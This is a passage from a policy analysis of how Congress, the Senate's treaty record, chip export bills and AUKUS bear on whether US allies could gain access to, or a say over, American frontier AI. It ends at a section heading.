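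### Why an ally might decline to buy

Some of the objections come from the programme's stated aims. Trump's order describes the goal as spreading American "technologies, standards, and governance models" and securing continued American dominance, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Commerce setting up new AI export regime*. A European official could conclude that the programme is meant to create dependence on the United States. Europeans already rely on American cloud services and fighter jets, but AI may run far more of an economy than any earlier product, and a supplier can withdraw it much faster.

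After the June restrictions, buyers had good reason to worry about this, and the programme has no published answer. Commerce could have promised buyers of an approved package, for example, 60 days' notice of any restriction or a basic level of service in an emergency. The April call for proposals contains no such promise. Such a promise would rarely constrain the United States much, though officials would resist giving up the power to act quickly against a dangerous model. Applications closed on 30 June, the day the restrictions ended. The 78 received show only that American companies want to sell, not whether foreign buyers still trust them.

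Loyal allies may also be the lowest priority for American support. The Commerce Department tells applicants that their case is generally stronger where that support could decide whether a buyer chooses American technology or a rival from a country such as China. Britain is unlikely to put Chinese AI in its hospitals, so a sale there does less to keep buyers from choosing Chinese technology than a sale to a government seriously considering a Chinese bid. Commerce can still approve packages for any market, but an ally's reliability may weaken its bargaining position.

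The programme may also not change much. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the administration should use it as economic statecraft, and warn against simply approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. Salesforce, for example, told Stan's outlet that its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, so it has little need for introductions to foreign ministries. Government help could matter much more to a smaller company, or in a country where a Chinese rival offers cheap loans.

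The programme's documents are good evidence of intent. Officials wrote them to recruit sellers, and they consistently treat allies as markets to win. They provide almost no evidence about results, including how many packages foreigners will buy, at what price, and whether approved companies really get licences sooner. By early December 2026, the first packages had been on the menu for less than three weeks, so it was too early to expect sales. Commerce is collecting some of the data needed to test whether the programme works, because each applicant has to name its foreign competitors in its target markets. It could later check whether approved consortia won more contracts against Chinese bidders than similar American companies did without the programme's help. But much of that information is commercially confidential, and allies may never see it.

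## What Congress has proposed and voted on who gets American technology

The exports programme rests on an executive order, so a later president can end it without asking Congress. Laws are harder to undo. In 1946 Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from atomic research British scientists had helped carry out, and did not reverse it for 12 years.

### How Britain lost atomic cooperation and got it back

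In August 1943, in Quebec, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill secretly agreed that neither the United States nor Britain would use the atomic bomb against a third country without the other's consent. On paper, this gave Britain shared control of the bomb. Britain did consent before the United States bombed Japan, though by then its consent was close to a formality. Churchill asked for much less in commercial gains, leaving the American president to decide which benefits Britain would get after the war.

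Congress as a whole did not know about this agreement when it passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, often called the McMahon Act after the senator who introduced it. It did know that British police had arrested Alan Nunn May, a British physicist on the wartime project, earlier that year after a Soviet spy ring was exposed in Canada. The act made almost everything about atomic weapons secret by default. It also barred officials from exchanging information with other countries, even on industrial uses, until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. The act made no exception for allies, and neither did the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic.

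Leading senators learned of the British veto in 1947 and were appalled. Two Republicans, Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper, insisted that it be ended. Britain badly needed the Marshall Plan aid that Congress was about to consider, and in January 1948 it gave up the veto in return for a limited exchange of technical information. An ally that gets a say over AGI through a private understanding with a president could face similar opposition once the Senate finds out.

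Over the next decade, several events won votes for sharing with Britain. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, ending the monopoly that American secrecy had protected. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957, which gave it results worth trading and showed that shutting it out had not worked. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower promised Britain he would ask Congress to change the law. Spy scandals hurt the case for sharing. Klaus Fuchs, who had worked on the bomb in New Mexico as part of the British team, confessed in 1950 to passing secrets to Moscow, which wrecked talks on closer cooperation.

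The 1958 amendment let the government share weapon designs and nuclear materials with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. Only Britain qualified. Sputnik and the British hydrogen bomb came so close together that it is hard to say which mattered more to Congress, but Britain got American help only after showing that it could manage without it. Few allies could pass a similar test for frontier AI, and AI could change beyond recognition in the 12 years Britain waited. Britain regained only knowledge and materials, and never its general veto over American use of the bomb.

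### Did the GAIN AI Act put Americans ahead of allies?

Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren proposed the GAIN AI Act (Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence) in September 2025 as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026. They complained that Americans were waiting months for advanced AI chips while chipmakers sold the chips to countries under US arms embargoes or countries close to them.

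Their remedy was a right of first refusal for American buyers. Suppose Nvidia had agreed to sell 10,000 chips to a company in China. To get an export licence, it would have had to announce the price and quantity, give American buyers at least 15 business days to request the chips on the same terms, and sell to those buyers first. It would also have had to certify that no American orders were waiting and that the sale would not create a backlog. Without this certification, Commerce would have had to refuse the licence.

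The amendment as Banks and Warren submitted it would not have put a British buyer behind every American in the queue (Congressional Record, *GAIN AI Act of 2025*). Neither would the version that John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, prepared for the House in October (House Select Committee on the CCP, *GAIN AI Act of 2025*, 2025).

| | Senate amendment | House bill |
|---|---|---|
| Sales that need a licence under the bill | Sales to any country outside three favoured groups | Sales to countries of concern, or to companies based there |
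| Sales where Americans come first | Countries under a comprehensive arms embargo, and countries that host or plan to host their military or intelligence facilities | Countries under arms embargoes or terrorism controls, plus Hong Kong and Macau |
| What allies get | No new licence requirement for the favoured groups | Fewer licences for chips that a trusted American company owns and controls |

The country groups favoured in the Senate text come from existing export rules and include Britain, Japan, Germany, Poland, Israel and Taiwan. The text therefore gave American buyers priority over buyers in adversary countries and a few countries close to them, but not over buyers in ordinary allied countries.

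Both texts could still have affected allies indirectly. A company seeking a licence to sell to China would have had to show that it wasn't giving any "foreign persons" better prices or terms than Americans. A discount for a German university could have put at risk a licence to sell the same chip to China. Allies also got no priority. If Nvidia had to offer chips ordered by a Chinese customer to someone else first, a company in Manchester waiting for chips would have had no right to them.

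Under the Senate text, partners outside the favoured groups, such as Qatar, would have needed licences. Banks and Warren added a non-binding statement that Commerce should deny licences for the most powerful chips, and they did not limit it to adversaries.

More usefully for these partners and for allies, Moolenaar proposed letting a "trusted" American company ship chips without some of the existing licences to any country that was not of concern. The company had to keep ownership and control of the chips, and at least half of its total computing power had to stay in the United States. A Norwegian data centre full of American-owned chips would have qualified, but one that the Norwegian government owned would not.

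### Banks and Warren against Sacks

The Senate passed its defence bill, which included the GAIN AI Act, in October 2025. The vote was 77 to 20, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Scott Advances Housing, National Security, and Supply Chain Wins in NDAA*. David Sacks, then Trump's leading AI adviser, opposed the act, and Nvidia lobbied against it with White House backing. The negotiators who merged the House and Senate bills left the act out, and Trump signed the final law in December. The committee's *Scott Highlights Banking Wins in FY26 NDAA, Condemns CCP Influence* (2025) does not list the act among its successes.

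Banks and Warren agree on very little, so their partnership is more informative than a bill from two Republicans would be. Banks worries mostly about China, while Warren also distrusts large technology companies and did not want to protect Nvidia's sales in China. Sacks wanted the world to run on American chips, and a rule that slowed exports worked against that goal. The dispute was therefore between people who wanted to restrict chip exports, including members of both parties, and people who wanted to promote them.

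This is mildly encouraging for allies. Two senators who wanted to put Americans first wrote an exemption for most US allies, even though a chip shortage gave them a decent excuse not to. But they gave up almost nothing by including it, because their target was China. If the shortage became much worse, the same coalition could change a definition to give Americans priority over buyers in Denmark or Japan too, and allies would then need help from people like Sacks.

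### The MATCH Act and the other chip bills of 2026

Supporters of export controls tried again with three bills, which they wanted to attach to the NDAA for fiscal 2027. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes their terms:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and others as powerful, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Congress would also get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
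- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips shipped abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Allied governments would have 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

The AI Overwatch Act keeps part of the GAIN AI Act. According to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports the bills, sales of less advanced chips could go ahead only if they did not harm American supply. This condition should cause allies little trouble. The Chip Security Act would affect them more, since Warren wants it to cover "any chip that leaves the United States". A Danish hospital that bought its own chips might have to accept American monitoring of their location, though it could still run whatever it liked on them.

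The MATCH Act is the hardest on allies. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China, and American law can apply to the company because its machines contain American technology. In late November 2026, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed Dutch opposition to the bill at a meeting of EU trade ministers, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), the Chinese state agency Xinhua's retelling of a Politico report. The EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, said "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed."

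Supporters point out that American toolmakers already lose Chinese sales because of US controls, and that those controls achieve much less if a Dutch or Japanese company supplies the machines instead. Lawmakers also softened the bill during negotiations, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China rather than being banned from doing so.

Even so, the bill would weaken an ally's best argument for a share in AGI. The Netherlands can now ask for something in return for its restraint toward China, as the National Security Strategy encourages allies to do. If Congress imposes that restraint on Dutch machines by law, the Dutch will have much less to offer. None of the reported terms would give them access to better models in exchange, and nobody in Congress has proposed giving them a say over American AI.

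In July 2026 the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee planned to include all three bills in a package of changes to the Senate's defence bill, according to an article posted by Senator Banks's office, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). The White House opposed the bills in August, Semafor reported, while American Compass, Heritage Action and the Foundation for American Innovation pressed House Republican leaders to accept them. This was another split on the right, between the president and groups that usually support him.

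On 3 December Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed. The same day Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to Scott's committee that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). By 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach all three bills to the defense bill but had not released the final text. The bills were close to becoming law, though Congress still had to pass the package and Trump could veto it.

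### Democrats who oppose sharing with Israel

The same defence bill would share technology with an ally through the United States-Israel Defense Technology Cooperation Initiative, which covers AI, cybersecurity, drones and missile defence. A Pentagon official would coordinate joint research, testing and production. Both the House and Senate versions include the initiative, according to JINSA (2026), a think tank that favours close military ties with Israel. AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobby group, reports in *House Includes Key U.S.–Israel Defense Measures in FY27 NDAA* (2026) that the House also authorised $750 million for joint programmes, including $50 million for emerging technologies.

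Resistance came mainly from the left. In a July letter published by Senator Welch's office (2026), opponents urged senators to block debate on the whole bill until they could vote on the Israeli provisions and on the size of the Pentagon budget. In November, twelve senators, about a quarter of the Democratic caucus, asked congressional leaders to remove the cooperation provisions. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland led the group, which included Warren and Bernie Sanders, according to *Democratic senators seek to remove US-Israel defense cooperation from spending bill* (Caney and Sokol, 2026). Six House Democrats, including Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, made a similar demand on 1 December.

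Most of these lawmakers are angry about Israel's conduct in Gaza and the West Bank, so their opposition is weak evidence of how they would treat Canada. Both parties have supported sharing military technology with Australia and Britain under AUKUS. But some of the lawmakers' arguments would apply to any ally. The senators warned that the measure would give Israel "leverage over American weapons systems and military technology" and create dependencies that a later government would struggle to undo. The House members called the arrangement "far more difficult to restrict or disrupt" than ordinary military aid (Benari, 2026, *AOC, Tlaib lead Democratic push to block US-Israel defense cooperation*).

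An ally negotiating over AGI would face the same problem, because it wants an agreement that binds the next president. Opponents in Congress see that permanence as the main danger. Their objection applies more strongly to agreements that are worth more to Japan.

Warren's record shows how much the form of sharing matters. Her GAIN AI amendment exempted Israel and most other allies from the new chip licences, but a year later she signed the letter against building Israeli technology into American defence production. She may have become more critical of Israel in between, but the two positions are consistent. Joint weapons development creates obligations for both countries, whereas a chip sale ends when the customer has paid, and Washington can refuse the next one. An AGI partnership would be much more like joint weapons development.

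### Which votes count as evidence

Members of Congress voted directly on some of these measures, while others reached the floor only inside a much larger bill.

| Measure | Vote on the measure itself | Floor vote on a bill containing it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | None found | Senate, 77–20 (October 2025) | Left out of the final law |
| AI Overwatch Act | House committee, 42–2 | None found | Leaders agreed to attach it to the NDAA |
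| Chip Security Act | House committee, 42–0 | None found | Leaders agreed to attach it to the NDAA |
| MATCH Act | House committee approved a version | None found | Leaders agreed to attach it to the NDAA |
| US-Israel initiative | House committee refused to remove it | House, 216–212 (July 2026) | In both versions of the NDAA |
| Shaheen–Ricketts fund for allied purchases | None found | None found | No sign of progress |

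Votes on whole defence bills are weak evidence of support for individual provisions. The Senate passed the fiscal 2026 bill by 77 to 20 in October 2025, when it contained the GAIN AI Act, and by the same vote in December, when it did not. Some senators may have switched sides in between, but the totals don't show how much support the Act had. The October bill also contained a major housing measure, so a senator who cared about housing could have voted for it without having an opinion on chips.

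The House vote in July 2026 is even harder to interpret. The bill passed 216 to 212, largely on party lines (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). House Republicans had included the SAVE America Act, a disputed measure on voter eligibility (Ripon Advance, *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). Most Democrats voted against the bill, but that doesn't show that most of them oppose the US-Israel initiative it also contained.

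Committee votes are better evidence because members had a narrower choice. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's 42–2 and 42–0 votes show very broad support there for keeping chips from China. The most informative vote on sharing with allies came when Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked the House Armed Services Committee to remove the measure to share military technology, including AI, with Israel. Members of both parties rejected his amendment, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. Israel has unusually strong support in Congress, though, so the result may not extend to other allies such as Portugal.

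The negotiators of a must-pass bill accept provisions that they think won't lose the bill its majority, and remove ones that a powerful person strongly opposes. In 2025 opposition from the White House and Nvidia was enough to defeat the GAIN AI Act. A modest AI agreement with allies could pass as part of a must-pass bill without many members thinking about it. Negotiators could also remove it in a closed meeting, so that no one would have to vote against an ally in public.

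Congress has said almost nothing about allied access to frontier models. Members seem to have introduced no bill and published no open letter on the subject after the June shutdown or after Britain lost early testing in September. Both restrictions ended within weeks, which left little time for legislation, but members can publish a letter in a day, as they did over Israel. Most of them probably saw no advantage in campaigning for foreign users.

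### What the November 2026 elections changed

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, so they will control every committee from January 2027. They took at least 258 of 435 House seats, according to the Associated Press' *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026). They had 53 Senate seats, counting two independents, in early results reported in Newsroom America's *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check* (2026).

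Warren is the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls, so she is the obvious candidate to replace Scott as its chair. She supports all three chip bills. She would be stricter than Sacks about where chips go, though her GAIN AI amendment suggests she would still let most allies buy them. The Armed Services committees write the NDAA. Their senior Democrats in October were Jack Reed in the Senate and Adam Smith in the House, who would ordinarily become the chairs. Democrats would also take over the House Foreign Affairs Committee, where the AI Overwatch Act started.

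The Israeli measure could be harder to pass in later defence bills. Caney and Sokol report that people have mentioned Van Hollen as a possible challenger to Chuck Schumer for majority leader. Even if he doesn't run, a Democratic chair can leave a provision out of a first draft, and its supporters must find the votes to put it back.

The new Democratic majority still can't force Trump to share AI without Republican votes. Democrats hold 258 House seats and 53 Senate seats, so overriding a veto would take 32 House Republicans and 14 Republican senators if every member voted and no Democrat defected. The fund that Jeanne Shaheen and Pete Ricketts proposed to help allies buy American technology will need a new Democratic sponsor because Shaheen did not seek re-election.

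Committees do not need the president's signature to make officials testify. The Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary who signed the June letter to Anthropic, if he does not appear voluntarily at its 17 December hearing on Nvidia and China. A Democratic chair could call him back in 2027 and ask whether a foreign government can ever be a trusted partner.

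## Senate votes on treaties that limit US freedom of action

A treaty would be the most formal way to give allies a say over American AI, but it needs more votes than any other kind of agreement. The Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present and voting. Before that vote, a simple majority can attach conditions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026). A treaty that doesn't get a vote remains pending in the Senate from one Congress to the next.

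A president who lacks the Senate votes for a treaty can instead ask Congress to approve the agreement by ordinary law, which takes a majority in both houses and usually 60 senators to end debate. The president can also sign an executive agreement, which the Senate doesn't vote on.

### The record since 1920

| Measure | What the United States would accept | Vote | Yes votes needed | Republicans |
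|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Treaty of Versailles, 1920 | Membership of the League of Nations | 49–35 | 56 | 28–12 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | No chemical weapons, with international inspections | 74–26 | 67 | 29–26 |
| Byrd-Hagel resolution, 1997 | Nothing (senators set terms for a climate treaty) | 95–0 | Simple majority | None against |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1999 | No nuclear test explosions | 48–51 | 66 | 4–50 |
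| New START, 2010 | Limits on nuclear weapons, matched by Russia | 71–26 | 65 | 13–26 |
| Disability Convention, 2012 | Regular reports to a UN committee | 61–38 | 66 | 8–38 |
| Finland and Sweden joining NATO, 2022 | A duty to help defend two more allies | 95–1 | 64 | 47–1 |
| Law of the Sea Convention | Rules for the oceans and seabed mining | No vote | 67 if all vote | No vote |

These votes probably make the Senate look more willing to approve treaties than it is, because presidents and Senate leaders tend to hold back treaties that would lose. In the 60 years to 2015, the United States signed around 20 arms control agreements that affected its own weapons or forces. The Senate voted down only one, but it never voted on three others that it would probably have rejected, according to the Congressional Research Service (2015). Counting those three raises the failure rate from about one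 in twenty to one in five.

The Treaty of Versailles is the oldest case and one of the most relevant, because the League of Nations would have given foreign governments a formal voice in American decisions. Most senators, including most Republicans, voted to join on conditions that Republicans had written. President Wilson told Democrats to reject those conditions, and 23 did, enough to defeat the treaty.

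The Senate voted 57 to 20 to adopt a condition about voting power in the League, where Britain and its self-governing dominions had several votes and the United States had one. Until that changed, the United States would not be bound by League decisions unless Congress had agreed beforehand, according to Voteview's *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 226*. Forethought's plan for an international AGI project has a similar feature, since Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand could together block a major decision without support from other countries.

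### What opponents of the Disability Convention feared

The Disability Convention fell five votes short in the Senate, although it would have bound the United States very lightly. Countries that join must report every four years to a UN committee, which can make recommendations but can't enforce them. The George W. Bush administration negotiated the treaty, and supporters said it was modelled on the Americans with Disabilities Act, which Congress had passed 22 years before the Senate vote.

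In the Senate debate recorded in the Congressional Record's *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* (2012), Senator James Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican, objected to "unelected bureaucratic bodies" and feared that they would expand the treaty later. John Kerry, who managed the debate for the supporters, pointed out that no amendment could bind the United States without the Senate's consent. Inhofe accepted this but said these bodies could still change the treaty's meaning by "clarifying" vague passages.

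Mike Lee of Utah worried about parents who teach disabled children at home. Under the treaty, a child's best interests must be a primary consideration, and Lee doubted that a committee in Geneva should decide what those interests were. Kerry replied that the treaty created no rights enforceable in American courts. Lee then argued that courts sometimes borrow from international law anyway, and asked why the Senate should ratify a treaty that changed nothing. Kerry answered that it would change other countries. He said Americans could take part in discussions under the treaty and press foreign governments to raise their standards, which would help disabled American veterans when they travelled.

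Forty conservative and home-schooling organisations wrote to oppose the treaty. They cited the case of Carol Anne Bond, whom federal prosecutors had charged under the law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention after she tried to injure her husband's lover with irritant chemicals. Few senators in 1997 could have expected an arms control treaty to reach a private quarrel in Pennsylvania. (The Supreme Court sided with Bond in 2014, ruling that the law didn't cover what she did.)

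Supporters of an AGI treaty could not honestly say, as Kerry did in his main defence of the disability treaty, that American law would stay the same. Forethought's plan would ban American companies from training frontier models outside the project, and foreign votes could stop a deployment. But supporters could much more easily answer Lee's question about the point of ratifying, because the United States would get money, chips and perhaps a safer AGI in return. Some senators who saw no need for a disability treaty might think those benefits were worth a concession.

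### Royalties from the seabed

Of these treaties, the Law of the Sea Convention comes closest to an agreement on sharing gains. Suppose an American company produces $10 billion of oil a year from the continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from the coast. The United States would owe nothing for the first five years and 1% of the value, or $100 million, in the sixth. The rate would then rise by one percentage point a year to 7%, or $700 million. The money would go to the International Seabed Authority, which would distribute it to other member countries.

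Opponents called this a UN tax that would redistribute American wealth to governments that might be corrupt or hostile. They also objected to letting the Authority license deep seabed mining, and feared that other countries would use the treaty's tribunals to sue the United States over pollution.

Supporters answered that the United States would have a guaranteed seat on the Authority's council and could block any distribution of the royalties, which required the council's consensus. American oil companies would bear the cost, but they supported the treaty because they wanted secure legal title before spending billions on drilling. The navy wanted the treaty's guarantees of free passage. But by July 2012, 34 Republican senators had declared their opposition, the minimum needed to defeat a treaty when every senator votes, and Kerry never brought it to the floor.

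This is a discouraging precedent for paying allied governments out of AGI profits. The senators objected to a royalty of at most 7% on oil that companies had barely begun to look for, even though Washington could have blocked the payments. Forethought would give the eight allied founders 15% of an enormously valuable company. But much of the anger in 2012 was about sending money to unfriendly governments, an objection that would not apply to allies such as Japan and Canada.

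### Why some treaties passed

Party strongly affects these votes but doesn't fully explain them. All the arms control votes in the table took place under Democratic presidents, yet Republican support ranged from 29 of 55 votes for the Chemical Weapons Convention to 4 of 54 for the test ban two years later.

The chemical weapons treaty, which lets foreign inspectors into American chemical plants, is the best evidence that the Senate can accept a strong international body. But in 1985 Congress had ordered the army to destroy most of its old chemical weapons, so the treaty mostly made other countries do what the United States was already doing. The Senate also attached 28 conditions, one of which bars inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis. The chemical industry wanted the treaty, and Bob Dole, the 1996 Republican presidential candidate, endorsed it just before the vote.

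The test ban also matched existing practice, because the United States had not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992. But opponents wanted to keep the option of testing in case ageing warheads became unreliable, and doubted that monitors could detect small secret explosions. A senator could object to limits on frontier AI for similar reasons. Even if the United States had no plan to deploy a dangerous model, the senator might want it to be free to do so if China deployed one first. Verification would also be a problem, because inspectors can easily find a large data centre but would find it much harder to tell what it is computing.

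Military support helps but doesn't guarantee approval. Senior military leaders backed all four of these treaties, but the Senate approved only the chemical weapons treaty and New START, not the test ban or the Law of the Sea. Respected Republicans outside the Senate may also have lost influence over time. Dole, an 89-year-old disabled veteran, came to the Senate floor in December 2012 to support the Disability Convention, but 38 Republicans voted against it.

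Treaties that add allies pass the Senate much more easily. Besides Finland and Sweden, the Senate approved NATO membership for Montenegro by 97 to 2 in 2017 and for North Macedonia by 91 to 2 in 2019, both under Trump and before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It also approved defence trade treaties with Britain and Australia in 2010 without a roll call.

Joining NATO limits American freedom too, since a war over Finland could become an American war. But NATO's treaty requires each member to take only "such action as it deems necessary" when another is attacked. The Senate insisted on similar freedom in 1920, when it voted 56 to 26 to refuse any duty to defend another country unless Congress ordered it, according to Voteview. An AGI treaty with equally flexible wording would be much easier to pass. For example, the US could promise to consult its allies before deploying a model,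 but decide for itself how much weight to give their views. An ally that wants a veto would get very little from that promise.

In the Byrd-Hagel resolution, the Senate declared that the United States should not sign a climate agreement that limited rich countries' emissions unless it also limited developing countries' emissions in the same period, or one that would seriously harm the American economy. Some of the 95 senators who voted for it wanted a climate treaty and saw the resolution as advice to negotiators, so the vote overstates the hostility to a treaty. President Clinton never sent the Kyoto Protocol to the Senate. An AGI treaty among allies would face the same objection if it slowed American companies but not Chinese ones. Including China would address that objection, but the treaty would then lose the support of some senators who trust Japan and not China.

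### How presidents buy votes

In *The Ratification Premium*, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz study why arms control is harder for presidents with a reputation as doves. A hawk who says a treaty is safe is easy to believe, because he would normally oppose it. A dove might support it whether or not it was safe, so he needs an endorsement from legislators who know the subject, and those legislators can ask for something in return.

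While seeking Senate approval of New START, the Obama administration promised about $85 billion over ten years to maintain and modernise nuclear weapons, largely to satisfy Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican who had led the campaign against the test ban. After Republicans gained six Senate seats in November 2010, a staff member told Arms Control Today that "the price for New START just went up." Kyl voted no, but 13 other Republicans voted yes (ProPublica, *Senate Vote 298*), and the treaty passed with six more votes than it needed.

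A president seeking votes for an AGI treaty might have to offer data centres in particular states, or exempt military AI altogether. The exemption would be more serious for allies, because military AI may be where they most want a say.

Obama held the vote in December, after the midterm elections. *Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control* (2019) argues that this timing gave a few moderate Republicans enough political cover to support it. The Disability Convention also came up for a vote in a December after an election, but opponents objected to the timing. Kerry replied that the Senate had approved treaties in post-election sessions 19 times since the 1970s. Timing can therefore help a treaty, but probably not one that most Republicans already dislike.

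In *Public Opinion and Senate Treaty Ratification*, Jeong (2020) found that public opinion had a mostly significant but indirect influence on senators' votes on New START and the test ban. Most polls are too small to show opinion in states like Wyoming or Vermont, so Jeong estimated opinion in each state using multilevel modelling with post-stratification. This method uses a national poll to estimate how different groups of people answer, then weights those answers by each group's share of a state's population. Two nuclear treaties are a small basis for predicting a vote on AI, but the result suggests that favourable national polls wouldn't be enough to move a hostile senator.

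### An AGI treaty in the Senate of 2027

Democrats won the last undecided Senate race, in Alaska, and will hold 56 seats from January 2027, up from the 53 in early results, according to *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska* (Altimari and Lesniewski, 2026). Republicans will hold 44. If all senators vote, a treaty needs 67 votes, so a united Democratic caucus would need 11 Republicans, a quarter of them.

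Democrats are unlikely to vote together, because eight of the nine seats they gained are in states that Trump won in 2024, including Mississippi, Kansas and Texas. If all eight of those new senators refused to give foreigners a veto over American AI, supporters would need 19 Republican votes.

The table below assumes that all 56 Democrats vote yes and that Republicans split as they did on an earlier treaty.

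| Republicans vote as they did on | Share voting yes | Yes votes from 44 Republicans | Total | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Test ban, 1999 | 7% | 3 | 59 | Fails by 8 |
| Disability Convention, 2012 | 17% | 8 | 64 | Fails by 3 |
| New START, 2010 | 33% | 15 | 71 | Passes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | 53% | 23 | 79 | Passes |

If the sovereignty bloc of 2012 keeps its share of the Republican Party, it can still defeat a treaty without any Democratic votes, but the treaty would pass if three more Republicans supported it.

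Only about 11 of the 38 senators who voted against the Disability Convention in 2012 should still be in the Senate, among them Lee, Rand Paul and the Republican leader, John Thune. But the Republicans who broke with their party are also leaving. Of the eight who supported the convention, only John Barrasso and Lisa Murkowski should remain, and Murkowski is the last of the 13 who voted for New START. A treaty negotiated by a Democratic president may therefore get less Republican support now than New START did in 2010.

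Until January 2029, any treaty would have to come from Trump, since only the president can submit one. The reasoning of Kreps and colleagues suggests that Trump's support would reassure Republicans that the treaty wasn't a giveaway. If all 44 voted yes, the treaty would need 23 Democrats, and if only 30 did, it would need 37. Many Democrats value alliances, but some would not want to give Trump a victory or protect AI companies from regulation. A Trump treaty could probably win more votes than the same text from a Democratic president. So far, Trump has shown no interest in negotiating a treaty that gives allies a vote.

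### Passing an agreement without two-thirds

The Senate approved the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) 61 to 38 in 1993, the same count that later fell short for the Disability Convention. A simple majority was enough for NAFTA because Congress treated it as an ordinary law under special trade rules. An AGI agreement would probably need 60 votes to end debate, meaning 56 Democrats and 4 Republicans. It would also need approval from the House, which Democrats will control, and the president's signature.

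NAFTA is also a useful example of shared control. If the United States puts an anti-dumping duty on Canadian lumber, Canada can challenge the decision before a panel drawn from both countries instead of an American court, and the panel's ruling is binding. Canada insisted on keeping these panels when Trump renegotiated NAFTA. The Senate approved the new agreement by 89 to 10 in January 2020, and Trump signed it. The United States may have tolerated the panels partly because they only decide whether American officials followed American law. Allies could propose something similar for AI, such as a joint panel that checks whether an AGI project has met safety rules written by Congress. This would give allies much less control than a veto, but an America First president has already accepted a similar arrangement.

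Presidents often prefer to bypass Congress. In *Dysfunctional Diplomacy*, Peake examines 1,000 treaties and more than 3,000 executive agreements from 1949 to 2020, and finds that agreements presidents make alone are weaker and less legitimate. Party conflict encourages presidents to use these agreements, because a treaty needs a two-thirds Senate vote, which one party can rarely supply. Belfield's partnership could begin as an executive agreement, though opponents in Congress could refuse to fund the American share.

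A new president can also quickly end an agreement made without a Senate vote. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, all without a Senate vote. An ally that closed its own AI project in return for American access would be taking a large risk, because the next president could end that access.

### Can a later president leave?

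Senate approval of a treaty gives an ally less protection than it might expect. In 1988 the Senate voted 93 to 5 for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, but Trump withdrew the United States from it in 2019 without asking the Senate. In 2020 he also withdrew the country from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights. In January 2026 he ordered withdrawal from the UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved in 1992. Before 2023 Congress rarely tried to stop presidents from leaving treaties. Roll Call's *The Senate's treaty oversight has atrophied just as it's needed most* (2022) quotes Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, saying that no president should be able to leave a treaty without congressional approval.

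Kaine and Marco Rubio, then a Republican senator and now Trump's secretary of state, got this rule adopted for NATO. The Senate voted 65 to 28 for their amendment in July 2023, and it became law that December as part of the annual defence bill. A president may not withdraw from NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, and may not spend federal money on leaving. Congress could add the same protection to an AGI agreement. The 65 votes are encouraging, though senators were protecting a popular, 74-year-old alliance rather than a new one that restricted American companies.

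Nobody has tested the NATO law in court. When President Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court threw out the case without deciding whether he had that power. A president could argue that the Constitution gives him control over withdrawal whatever Congress says, and judges might again decline to decide.

A president can stay in NATO and refuse to send troops. The gap between membership and cooperation would be wider in an AGI partnership, because the US government could remain a member while cutting off its allies' access within hours. The foreign data centres and divided weights in Forethought's plan would still protect allies if a president ignored the treaty, but they would also make it much harder to get 67 senators to approve the treaty.

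## AUKUS, a case where both parties agreed to share technology

In 2010 the Senate approved defence trade treaties meant to let American companies send many kinds of military technology to Britain and Australia without a licence, but companies barely used them. The two allies did not get an exemption worth using until September 2024, as part of AUKUS, the security pact they had announced with the United States in 2021.

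AUKUS is probably the best recent example of American politicians agreeing to share sensitive technology with allies. Joe Biden negotiated the pact, Donald Trump kept it, and large majorities in Congress supported it. Pillar I is a plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Pillar II covers joint work on other military technology, such as AI, undersea drones, quantum devices and hypersonic missiles.

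### Why companies ignored the treaties

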